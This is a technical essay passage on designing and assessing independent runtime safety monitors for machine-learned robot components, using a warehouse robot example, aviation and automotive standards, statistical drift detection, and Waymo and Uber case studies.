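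Fenn and colleagues also warn against feeding the monitor data from the component's preprocessing, the software that prepares sensor data for the network. That software would then have to meet the monitor's higher standard, or the monitor would be no more trustworthy than the component. On the warehouse robot, a noise filter written for the learned component might delete the few lidar points that come from a worker's hand before they reach the monitor.

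### A sensor of its own

The monitor needs its own sensor if the failure of a shared one could injure someone. If it used the detector's camera, a smear on the lens could hide a worker from both the monitor and the detector. For a lesser hazard, such as a parcel on the wrong shelf, sharing the camera may be acceptable.

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls. They propose adding a different type of sensor. Engineers have to choose one that can detect what the first sensor misses. A lidar might not help, because its laser can pass through the wall, but an ultrasonic sensor would probably detect it.

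The extra sensor can also be very simple. Fenn and colleagues describe a separate channel that measures only the conditions known to degrade a network, such as low light. A cheap photocell could measure light on the warehouse robot, but it would not help with conditions that nobody had linked to errors.

Fenn and colleagues also cite the opposing view that the monitor should use the same inputs as the main system, because the main system's perception will always be more capable than the monitor's. This argument is strong for a car that has to interpret traffic but weaker for a slow robot, whose monitor only needs to detect whether something is too close.

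Engineers can also break the rule by sharing data in the other direction. If they connect the monitor's lidar to the detector to make the detector more accurate, a misaligned lidar can cause errors in both. Following the rule therefore keeps useful data from the detector, and it also adds the price and weight of the second sensor.

### Memory, processing time, power and clock

Fenn and colleagues list the conditions under which current aviation practice would let a monitor compensate for a less trusted function. One condition is that no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail. They think isolation could meet this condition in principle. The table shows how shared resources on the warehouse robot could violate it.

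| Shared resource | Possible failure | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A bug in the detector's software overwrites the monitor's stopping distance | Separate memory, or hardware that blocks the write |
| Processing time | The detector occupies the processor, and the lidar check runs 0.3 seconds late while the robot travels 60 centimetres | A separate processor, or reserved time slots |
| Power | The arm's motors draw a surge of current, the voltage drops and the monitor restarts | A separate power supply |
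| Clock | The clock stops, so an old lidar scan still looks recent | A separate clock |

A separate computer with its own power supply and clock removes all four links, but it is expensive and adds another part that can break. Partitioning a shared computer is cheaper, but the safety case depends on the software and hardware that enforce the partition.

### Different methods and a simple design

Engineers should build the monitor with different methods and data from those used for the component, because copies share design errors. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. In its July 1996 report, the inquiry board traced the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. One unit was a backup for the other, but both had the same hardware and software.

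The software tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The value was too large because Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, for which engineers had written the code. The active unit shut down, and the rocket's computer could not switch to the backup, which had failed for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

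The warehouse team would repeat this mistake if it trained a second network on the detector's images and used it as a monitor. Different methods and data reduce the risk, but they require more development work and perhaps a second team. Hawkins and colleagues extend the principle to design reviews, where a high-risk system may need reviewers from a different organisation.

The monitor should also be simple enough to verify. NASA uses Copilot, a set of tools for writing monitors, on experimental drones and rovers. Engineers describe the conditions to check in a specialised language, and Copilot translates them into a program in C, a common language for embedded software. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, illustrate this with a thermostat that switches on the heating when the average of five temperature readings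 falls below 18 degrees. The C program contains no loops that could run forever, and it needs only a fixed amount of memory because it stores five readings and overwrites the oldest at each step.

The translation could introduce errors, so a second tool, CopilotVerifier, checks it for each monitor. It proves that the description and the C program start in matching states and that every step keeps them matching, so they trigger the same alarms for the same inputs. While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, including one where the C program gave the sign of zero as 1, where Copilot defines it as 0. They later used the tool on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

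The proof does not show that engineers chose the right conditions. It also assumes that the C compiler is correct and that the code responding to an alarm does not alter the monitor's memory. The team used randomised tests and measurements, rather than the proof, to show that the Langley monitors used limited time and memory.

The cost of simplicity is that the monitor often cannot tell a person from a pallet.

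### Thresholds, delays and halts

The learned component must not be able to change the monitor's thresholds, delay its response or clear a halt. One of the Copilot monitors checks whether two aircraft are too close. It reads its four thresholds from external variables, so the same monitor can be used for different aircraft. Scott and colleagues expect the thresholds to stay constant during use, but the monitor does not enforce this.

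With a similar design on the warehouse robot, a policy update that changed a shared setting from 1 metre to 0.1 metres would almost disable the monitor without changing its code. Engineers can prevent this by storing the thresholds in memory that the policy cannot write to, but they then need an approved monitor update whenever the robot moves to a warehouse with a different floor. The monitor's stop command should also go straight to the brakes, because a busy motion policy could delay a command that passed through it.

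After a halt, the monitor by Obi and colleagues rejects every further action. An ordinary maintenance feature could break this rule on the warehouse robot. Suppose a program restarts the robot's software whenever the robot has stood still for a minute. If the restart erases the record of the halt, the robot starts driving again with the fault still present.

A person therefore has to inspect the robot and clear the halt. If each of 200 robots halts once a day and a reset takes three minutes, staff spend ten hours a day on resets. Engineers can reduce this by letting the monitor, but not the policy, end an ordinary stop once the path has been clear for a few seconds. A person would then need to inspect and reset the robot only after a suspected fault.

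### Failures of the monitor itself

A monitor that has stopped working is easy to overlook because the robot usually drives well without it. If the monitor sends a signal only when the robot must stop, a broken cable and a clear aisle both produce no signal. In a safer design, the monitor sends a signal that permits movement after each completed check, and the brakes close if no signal arrives for 0.1 seconds. Engineers have to add the 20 centimetres the robot can travel in that time to the stopping distance.

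The permission to drive must depend on the check, because if a separate timer sent it, the robot would keep driving after the check had frozen. The lidar can also fail by repeating an old scan, so the monitor should confirm that each scan is new and that a fixed part of the robot's frame appears at the right distance.

If a robot is designed to stop whenever its monitor fails, a monitor failure can stop a robot that may otherwise be working. If each monitor fails once in 2,000 hours, a fleet of 200 robots working 16 hours a day will have about 1.6 of these stops a day. That rate is usually acceptable in a warehouse. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it needs a backup that can keep flying it safely.

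### Leaving the component undisturbed

The monitor must not change the component's behavior or timing. Suppose engineers insert code into the motion policy to copy its commands to the monitor, and the code adds 10 milliseconds to each control cycle. The policy now acts on older data than it did in its tests, so the test results may no longer apply.

Schumann and Moosbrugger point out that inserted code may also require costly re-certification. They therefore run a version of R2U2, the NASA monitor used in the runway study, on a separate co-processor. R2U2 must leave the monitored system's functions, timing and certifiability unchanged and stay within limits on size, weight, power and data traffic.

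*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) describes another version for drones. It only reads sensor values from the data bus and runs on a reprogrammable chip already on board, so engineers did not have to add hardware or insert code. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) reports a hardware-based monitor on an unmanned aircraft that also collects its data without interfering.

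However, such a monitor can use only data that the system already sends. If the warehouse detector does not send its confidence scores, the monitor cannot read them without a change to the detector.

Interference can also lead developers to switch a monitor off. The Uber test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had a second safeguard, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, this system was off whenever Uber's software drove the car. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also could not prioritize between commands if both systems sent them.

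Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are the manufacturer's simulations, but they suggest the disabled system would probably have prevented her death. Uber's own software did not replace Volvo's braking system. To avoid reacting to false alarms, it delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting a hazard and relied on the human operator to intervene.

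After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. The warehouse team would face a similar choice if the monitor's laser disturbed a sensor that the policy needed. The team should fix the interference before the robot drives near people, even if this delays deployment.

### Adelard's monitor template

A safety case has to connect these design choices to a claim about the whole robot. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British consultancy Adelard, provide a template for this argument. Their example is a sensor that uses machine learning and has a monitor made up of several guards. The top claim is that the combination has a required safety property. It rests on three supporting claims:

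- The learned sensor meets its own performance requirement.
- The guards detect when the system is about to leave its permitted operating region.
- A recovery action brings it back into that region.

A side claim, which Bloomfield and colleagues regard as the difficult part, explains why these claims together justify the top one. Suppose the warehouse detector finds 95% of people, the guards detect obstacles within two metres, and the brakes stop the robot in one metre. All three claims could be true, and the robot could still hit a worker whose raised arm is above the lidar's plane. The side claim has to show that the guards cover the cases the detector misses.

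The template uses three types of guard. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the network performs poorly, a health guard checks for signs of trouble in the network, and a behaviour guard checks the network's inputs and outputs against permitted limits. Bloomfield and colleagues exclude machine learning from all three because the guards need more assurance than the sensor, and learned guards might be impossible to verify.

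Developers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. One is that a guard sometimes takes too long, and the template's suggested remedy is a simpler guard and a warning when it falls behind. Another is that an overcautious guard could make the wider system unsafe, for example if a warehouse robot brakes suddenly in front of a forklift. Finding these defeaters depends on the people who review the case. The template structures the argument, but developers still have to supply the evidence.

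### The conflict between independence and insight

A health guard, which monitors a network's internal activations, may detect trouble before the robot moves dangerously, whereas the lidar check responds only when something is too close. But health guards are hard to reconcile with the independence rules, because the activations depend on the same camera image and training as the detector's output. A flaw in either can affect both the detector and its monitor.

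Bloomfield and colleagues describe a network that learns to output a confidence value c alongside its prediction P. During training, the program scores an adjusted prediction:

cP + (1 − c)T

Here T is the correct answer. Suppose a person is present, so T is 1, but the network predicts 0.2. With a confidence of 0.25, the adjusted prediction is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Low confidence therefore reduces the error, but training also penalises it, so the network learns to output low confidence mainly when its prediction is likely to be wrong.

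The network's confidence value can help detect unfamiliar conditions, but it is not a probability. Engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing and repeat the tests after every change to the network. Bloomfield and colleagues also doubt that this value provides enough diversity by itself.

One proposal is to add a health guard that repeatedly changes the most influential parts of the input and counts how often the output stays the same. If the detector still reports a person in 17 of 20 altered images, the confidence is 85%. This method doesn't need access to the network's internals, but it only compares the network's outputs with each other. If the detector misses a worker in dark clothing in all 20 images, it receives a confidence of 100%. The method is also slow. If each run of the detector takes 10 milliseconds, 20 consecutive runs take 0.2 seconds, in which the robot travels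 40 centimetres.

The warehouse team could use both kinds of monitor if it gave them different permissions. A monitor that reads activations could slow the robot early, making hard stops rarer. It should not be able to relax the lidar check, and the safety case should not count it as independent protection. It would still add a risk, because someone could keep the robot slow by showing the camera a pattern that lowers its confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues identify this kind of attack as a threat to the system's availability.

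### Finding hidden links

A common-cause failure happens when one event or flaw makes both the component and its monitor fail. To look for shared dependencies that could cause one, engineers list everything each depends on, from the sensor to the brakes, and compare the two lists. For each shared item, they ask how it could fail and what the component and monitor would then do. The table shows some shared dependencies that a drawing of the warehouse robot's computers might not include.

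| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Staff move a packing station, but the map still marks its old position, so the policy drives fast and the monitor applies a loose limit | Use the strictest limit when the lidar and the map disagree |
| Calibration | Technicians use the lidar to calibrate the camera, so a 10% error in the lidar makes both overestimate distances | Check both against a measured target |
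| Training data | Engineers tune the monitor on the detector's training recordings, which contain no crouching workers | Collect separate data for the monitor |
| Software library | Both use the same faulty routine to convert sensor positions | Use a different routine in the monitor |
| Brakes | The policy and the monitor both depend on the same worn brakes | Test the brakes regularly and add a second brake if necessary |

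The calibration error is particularly hard to notice because the two sensors agree with each other. Comparing them more often would not help.

A list of parts can still miss causes outside the robot, such as the fog near the cold store. Engineers therefore need a second pass for conditions such as dust, glare and missed maintenance. Hawkins and colleagues prompt this analysis with guide words, including "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". The second phrase could lead engineers to ask what happens when a distance measurement is wrong by 10%, as well as when it is missing.

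Engineers have to match the remedy for a common-cause failure to its cause. Bloomfield and colleagues give two examples of such causes: a shared external system such as GPS, and situations that are difficult for both sensors. They suggest using different types of input, running the guards on a different computer, or justifying the remaining dependence and including it in the confidence estimate.

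The analysis can also show that one source is sending different information to two parts. If a faulty connection sends the detector one speed and the monitor another, each may work correctly on its own data while their combined response is wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues include such faults among their defeaters and recommend that developers model them explicitly.

No analysis can prove that the list is complete. The list is useful mainly because each known link has an owner and a remedy, or a stated reason for accepting it.

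### What the standards ask for

Four documents approach separation in different ways.

| Document | Main approach to separation |
|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | The monitor, switch and recovery functions need the assurance level that the complex function's task would require, and designers must protect the monitor from corruption by unassured data |
| IEC 61508, on the functional safety of electronic systems in general | Safety functions should be independent of ordinary control functions, or the whole system must meet the safety requirements |
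| ISO 26262, on road vehicles | Failures must not spread between elements in ways that violate a safety requirement, and splitting a requirement between elements calls for independence |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, on artificial intelligence and functional safety | It describes ways to supervise learned components with conventional ones, but sets no requirements |

The car standard distinguishes "freedom from interference" from "independence". Freedom from interference means that no failure in one element, such as a detector overwriting the monitor's memory, causes another element to fail. Independence also requires that the elements have no common cause of failure. The warehouse monitor can be free from interference if it has its own computer, but it is not independent because fog is a common cause of failure.

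IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating what fraction of hardware failures will affect several channels at once, but it gives no comparable figure for two perception systems with the same blind spot. ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety, and one category covers AI that has no effect on a safety function because the two are sufficiently separated. The goal would be to separate the warehouse detector from the lidar monitor in this way, though a shared map or calibration could undermine that separation.

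Civil aviation assigns assurance levels from E to A, the strictest. Fenn and colleagues explain that if a monitor meets level A, the function it checks may need to meet only level C. They doubt that this works for learned functions. Developers would have to protect the monitor from failures in the learned function, bring that function up to level C, and show that the monitor detects all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions. It is unclear whether the last two are feasible.

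The second editions of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 came out in 2010 and 2018, before much of the current work on learned robot components. ASTM published the second edition of F3269 in 2021, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 followed in 2024. By 2025, committees were revising IEC 61508 and preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to succeed TR 5469.

### Reassessing the monitor after a change

Developers have to reassess the monitor whenever the component changes, because the monitor's coverage can fall, as Terrosi and colleagues showed in a simulation. The warehouse team would break this rule if it installed a new motion policy and kept the old coverage figure in its safety case.

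One of the main attractions of runtime monitors is that the unassured function can be upgraded after certification with few changes to the certification. Nagarajan and colleagues state that keeping those changes to a minimum is a goal of the second edition of F3269. Requiring a complete reassessment for every upgrade would remove much of this benefit.

The standard's process partly solves this problem. Developers divide the function's intended use into operating points, such as combinations of speed and sensor range. At each point, they need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they must develop it or prohibit operation at that point. In the standard, "coverage" means the resulting set of permitted conditions, not the probability of averting a hazard.

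If a new warehouse policy stays within those conditions, the proof that the brakes can stop the robot from 2 metres per second still applies, but the team must measure that probability again for the new policy. If the robot drives at 2.5 metres per second instead, the braking distance alone grows from 1 metre to about 1.56 metres, so the old limit no longer works.

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the analysis of hazardous failures after changing the design to mitigate one, because the change can introduce new failures. The same reasoning applies to software updates and replacement parts. For the warehouse robot, this means rechecking the list of shared items and running the new policy in simulation with the monitor on and off. A team that releases a policy every week would have to automate most of this work or release less often.

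## Tracking changes in behaviour after deployment

A robot can become less safe over several months while still passing every check its runtime monitor makes. Suppose dust builds up on the warehouse robot's camera lens until the person detector finds people at 5 metres instead of 8. The motion policy then brakes later, but the robot still stops outside the lidar monitor's limit, so the monitor records only passes and not the shorter detection distance.

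Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, explain why lasting errors should be treated separately from momentary ones. In a well-designed system, a single wrong output causes an accident only if something else fails at the same time, which becomes more likely the longer a component stays wrong. They propose combining checks on the present with checks on the recent past, which can reveal an oscillating output, and checks on the near future, which extrapolate a trend. A separate offline function would look for drift in the collected data.

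Kaakai and Raffi tested only the present-moment checks, on a network that inspects welds at a Renault plant. In an independent evaluation with 11,000 images, these checks caught at least 90% of the images with serious blur or bad lighting, but between 21% and 32% of their alarms were false. The evaluation provides no evidence about slower changes.

In the warehouse, such changes could come from several places.

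| What changes | Example | Possible trace in the fleet's records |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A new skylight lets low sun into one aisle | The detector finds people later in that aisle |
| Sensors | Repeated knocks tilt the camera | Camera and lidar positions disagree by a growing amount |
| Other software | A new planner sends more robots past the packing station | Emergency stops there become more frequent |
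| People's habits | Workers learn that the robots always stop, and step out in front of them | The average clearance shrinks |
| The learned component | Developers retrain the detector | The miss rate changes on the day of the update |

An operator can't track everything. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a short guide to robots and autonomous systems, recommends starting with the assumptions in the safety case that could become false during operation, such as a minimum light level for a camera.

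### Looking for evidence against the safety case

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, turn this advice into a method. They object that developers often monitor whatever data is available or choose measures by judgement alone. Their method starts from the finished safety case, which depends on predictions because developers write it before deployment.

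Engineers ask what could happen in operation to defeat each claim in the safety case. In a self-driving car example, one claim is that the object detector meets its safety requirement. Measurements of the detector's performance on the road could defeat this claim if they fall short of the requirement. Another claim is that the test platform represents the real car. A report that someone has replaced a sensor could defeat this claim, even if the new sensor is better, because the old test results might no longer apply.

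For each piece of potential evidence, engineers then define what to monitor, a criterion for judging it and a trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give nine examples.

| Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian detections across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the test distribution |
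| Changes to the vehicle's hardware | Possible effect on software performance | Notice of a change |
| Software errors discovered in operation | Errors in object detection | Notice of an error |
| Incident reports from operators | Incidents related to object detection | Notice of an incident that may be hazardous |
| Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Drift in the camera images | Rate of drift | Faster than the design assumed |
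| Version of the detection software | Any change | An unapproved version is running |
| Lidar health | Availability | No output reaches the object detector |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call all of these runtime monitors, although several are office procedures rather than software on the car. They set the first trigger at 10% worse than the test result because the detector had comfortably exceeded its requirement in tests. If the requirement allowed three misses per 1,000 miles and the tests showed two, for instance, the trigger would be 2.2. The car would then still meet the requirement, but the test results would no longer describe its performance well.

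One claim about the warehouse robot is that its brakes can slow it at 2 metres per second squared. Worn tyres would make this claim false. The robot can record its deceleration at every hard stop, and the operator can average the results for each robot over a week and investigate any robot whose average falls below 1.9. This would reveal the wear long before a robot failed to stop in time.

The method justifies each monitor, and reviewers can look for claims that have no monitor. But engineers can only list challenges they foresee. Incident reports may reveal some of the others, usually after something has gone wrong. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy worked through a simplified example and left it to later studies to evaluate how well the resulting monitors perform in operation.

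### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, has a similar purpose. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires developers to define measures called safety performance indicators, use fleet data to keep checking the safety case against them, and take countermeasures when an indicator crosses its limit.

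UL 4600 doesn't set a general acceptable limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that "safe" in the standard means that the whole product's remaining risk is acceptable, as defined in its safety case. Whoever writes the safety case therefore decides what counts as safe, and a lenient definition will lead to lenient indicators. Because the definition covers total risk, one indicator can get worse without making the product unsafe if something else compensates.

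UL 4600 is more specific about perception. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft required at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that are not there. An operator needs both rates because counting only misses can hide a rise in ghost objects. For example, if developers lower the warehouse detector's confidence threshold from 50% to 30%, it will miss fewer people, but the robots will stop more often for shadows.

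The 2024 paper on indicators also leaves open how developers can show that a set of indicators covers the whole safety case. The York method offers a partial answer, since engineers derive each monitor from a particular claim. It complements UL 4600, which requires measurement, by helping engineers choose what to measure. Neither the method nor the standard specifies how much data an operator needs to tell whether a change in an indicator is meaningful.

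### How much driving a 10% trigger needs

Suppose tests showed two missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles, and the operator checks each new block of 1,000 miles against the York trigger of 2.2. Misses come in whole numbers, so three or more would set it off. If misses occur independently, this happens in 32% of blocks when the rate hasn't changed and in 38% when it has risen by 10%. The trigger would cause frequent investigations and provide almost no information about whether the rate had risen.

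The operator has to collect more data before deciding. Let m be the number of misses that the old rate predicts for a given distance. The actual count varies randomly around m with a standard deviation of √m. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the operator should raise the alarm only above

m + 1.645√m

If the rate has risen by 10%, the average count is 1.1m. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise (statisticians call this 80% power), the alarm level must lie 0.842 standard deviations below that average:

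m + 1.645√m = 1.1m − 0.842√(1.1m)

The solution is m ≈ 640. At two misses per 1,000 miles, the fleet has to drive 320,000 miles. The alarm level is then about 681 misses, which is only 6.5% above the expected number. An operator who waited for the count to be 10% above the expected number would fail to detect a true 10% rise about half the time, however far the fleet drove.

*Investigation PE25013*, which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened in October 2025, puts the distance driven by Waymo's robotaxis at about two million miles a week. A fleet of that size covers 320,000 miles in little more than a day. A fleet of 200 warehouse robots, each driving 20 kilometres a day and missing two people per 1,000 kilometres, would need 80 days to cover 320,000 kilometres and reach 640 expected misses. Larger changes take much less time to detect. About ten expected misses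 are enough to detect a doubling of the miss rate, and the warehouse fleet would reach that number in a day or two.

The calculation assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate comes from tests that covered the same distance as the new data, each set needs about 1,260 expected misses, because both counts vary. Misses may also cluster, for example on one foggy morning. If clustering doubles the variance of the count, it also doubles the required distance.

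Fleet averages can also hide local problems. Suppose the miss rate doubles at one warehouse that accounts for a tenth of the fleet's driving. The fleet average rises by only 10%, and detecting that rise from the fleet total takes 640 expected misses. Detecting the change from the warehouse's own records takes only about ten, which arise in the time that the whole fleet takes to accumulate 100. But checking ten warehouses separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

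### Counting misses without the right answers

All of this depends on counting the misses. But nobody labels the images during operation, so the robot's records don't include misses, and operators have to use substitute measures.

**Audits** come closest to a true count. Reviewers watch a random sample of recordings and mark everyone the detector missed. This takes a lot of work. The 200 warehouse robots miss about eight people a day, so reviewers who watch a random twentieth of the recordings would find 0.4 misses a day on average and need more than four years to find 640. Reviewers also overlook people, particularly in dark or blurred images, where the detector is most likely to fail.

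Checking for **disagreement between sensors** takes much less work, because a program can flag every moment at which the lidar measured a person-sized moving object and the detector reported nobody. However, the count includes only the misses that the lidar catches. Suppose the detector misses 100 people in a clear month and the lidar catches 90 of them. In a foggy month, the detector misses 150 people, but the lidar catches only 85. The recorded misses would fall by 6% even though the real number rose by 50%.

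The detector's own later output can also be used to find people it missed earlier. If it first reports someone two metres away in the middle of an open aisle, that person was probably already visible before then. A program can search for such late detections without a second sensor, but it will not find people the detector never reported.

**Intervention counts** are the easiest to collect, since the monitor already logs each emergency stop, but they are the hardest to interpret because fewer interventions don't prove that the system is safe. If workers start keeping away from the robots, stops become rarer even if the detector has become worse. A retrained policy can also cause fewer stops while the monitor's coverage falls, as in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues.

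It is sensible to use sensor disagreement for frequent checks and a smaller random audit to estimate what share of misses those checks catch. If the lidar failed to flag a growing share of the misses found in the audit, the disagreement count has become unreliable. Reviewers should choose the audit sample at random, because a sample of flagged moments would include only misses that the lidar detected.

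### The cumulative sum chart

Small increases can also go unnoticed because each week's count looks normal. Suppose the warehouse fleet usually has ten flagged misses a week, and the next five weeks bring 11, 14, 15, 13 and 16. With an average of ten, a count of 16 or more occurs by chance about once in 20 weeks, so none of these counts is alarming on its own.

A cumulative sum chart adds up the excess. Each week, the operator updates a score S with

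S = max(0, S + x − k)

where x is the week's count and k is a reference value slightly above normal. The score rises when the count exceeds k, falls when it is lower, and never drops below zero. With k = 12 and an alarm level of 8, the five weeks give:

| Week | Count x | x − 12 | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | +3 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | +1 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | +4 | 10 |

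The score passes 8 in the fifth week, and the operator investigates. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good weeks would push the score far below zero, and later bad weeks would first have to bring it back up.

The reference value determines which changes the chart detects quickly. A value of 12 suits a rise from an average of 10 misses a week to about 14. After such a rise, the alarm comes in four to five weeks on average. If nothing changes, a false alarm occurs about once every year and a half. The same chart takes about five months to detect a rise from 10 to 11, the 10% rise in the York trigger. A lower reference value would detect such a small rise sooner, but the operator would have to raise the alarm level to avoid more false alarms.

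These figures assume that the robots drive the same distance each week. If the fleet drives 30% further before Christmas, the expected count rises to 13, and the chart will soon raise an alarm even though the robots have not changed. The operator should then scale k with the distance.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary statistical test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator decides in advance when to check the data. An operator who runs a 5% test on each week's data should expect two or three false alarms a year. Adding data to a single test and stopping at the first significant result causes a similar problem, because each check gives random variation another chance to produce a significant result.

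Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. In a simple version, the operator compares two possibilities, an unchanged average of 10 misses a week and a worse one of 14. Each week, the operator calculates how many times more probable the observed count is under the worse average:

1.4ˣ × e⁻⁴

Multiplying the weekly results gives a running score, which for the same five weeks is 0.74, 1.5, 4.3, 6.3 and 24.9. If the average is still 10, the probability that this score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the score as often as they like and raise the alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the fleet. In this example, the alarm also comes in the fifth week.

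This guarantee makes the score slow to detect a change that begins late. During a normal year, the score shrinks to a tiny fraction of its starting value, and if the detector then gets worse, the score needs about another year to climb back to 20. The cumulative sum chart avoids this delay with its floor at zero. It is otherwise almost the same calculation, because the logarithm of the running score changes each week by 0.336 × (x − 11.9), which is nearly proportional to x − 12. However, the floor also means that the chart will eventually give a false alarm.

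For a warehouse fleet, the chart is better for routine monitoring, where an occasional false alarm takes only a few hours to investigate. The sequential test suits a limited trial of new software, where the change happens on a known date and the operator wants to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### From an alarm to a decision

Someone must receive the alarm and have the authority to act on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that for self-driving cars, the necessary information may be spread among fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners, possibly in several countries. They therefore want one or more named organisations to collect it. In the warehouse, the operator has the recordings, the manufacturer knows how the detector works, and a contractor calibrates the cameras. If each looks only at its own records, all three could miss a growing calibration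 error.

The investigation begins with the parts of the safety case that the evidence affects. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list several explanations for a high miss rate. The tests or the design evidence may have been wrong, the surroundings may differ from what the developers expected, or someone may have set the trigger badly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only the vehicles in one region. A camera that drifts too fast can affect every component that uses it, so the investigation may lead to a part of the safety case far from where it began.

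The investigators then either rebut the evidence or take action. They might argue that other sensors compensate for the missed detections, or that the misses came from unusual weather that is unlikely to return. The first argument depends on the sensors failing independently. For the second, investigators should write down which weather they mean so that they can check the explanation against the next month's misses. A lack of accidents is weak support for either argument when accidents are rare.

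If no rebuttal holds, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest limiting use, for example by lowering speed or banning certain environments, or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. They also want developers to write the temporary limits into the safety case. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes a rapid response of this kind. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road and failed to stop. That day, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the fault as slowing but not stopping for water the car may be unable to cross, and records that every affected vehicle received the interim remedy.

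### Checking an update and undoing it

An investigation often ends with new software, which can introduce new faults. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, treat each new version of a robot's skill as a candidate that must pass four checks:

- Can the rest of the software still call it correctly?
- Do the existing safety rules still constrain it?
- Does the robot behave acceptably when using it?
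- Do the stop, fallback and recovery procedures still work?

After a candidate passes, it runs first in an isolated simulation and then in "shadow" mode, where it receives the working robot's inputs and calculates commands that the robot doesn't carry out. It takes control only after both stages, and monitoring continues so that the system can return to the old version.

Qin and colleagues tested this process on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of updates, with 15 random starting points. Installing every update immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. The staged process had a lower success rate, 67.4%, but no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40% of the faults that simulation alone had missed. When behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version succeeded in 79.8% of cases.

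The last figure means the return failed in about one case in five, so an operator also needs a way to stop the robots altogether. The experiment used a simulated arm with faults that the researchers had designed, and a fleet working among people would produce different figures. Shadow running also can't show how people would react to a new policy, however much data it collects. If the new policy would send a warehouse robot closer to a worker, the log contains the command but not the worker's reaction.

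A gradual release can fill this gap, but it is slow to reveal small changes. If the warehouse installs a new detector on 20 of its 200 robots, those 20 together miss about 0.8 people a day. With so few misses, it takes nearly two weeks to detect a doubled miss rate and more than two years to detect a 10% rise. The trial can therefore rule out large faults, but the warehouse has to use the fleet charts to find smaller ones after the full release.

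Going back to old software also helps only if the software caused the problem. If the miss rate rose because of dust in the warehouse, the old detector would have to work in the same dust. Going back can even cause a fault if other parts have changed since, for instance if the old policy can't read a new map format. The team therefore has to test going back to the old version before it releases the new one.

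### Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

In 2025, fleet data exposed a fault caused by such an update. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

The cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could register as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way, which the feature had not caused before. The feature had not changed, so a test of the new prediction software alone could easily have missed the problem.

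| Date in 2025 | Event, according to Waymo |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on. Field monitoring finds the event, later identified as the first |
| October | Engineers analyse a rising rate of such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides on a fix outside the normal release schedule |
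| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | The Safety Board reviews the risk, compares it with human drivers and decides on a recall |

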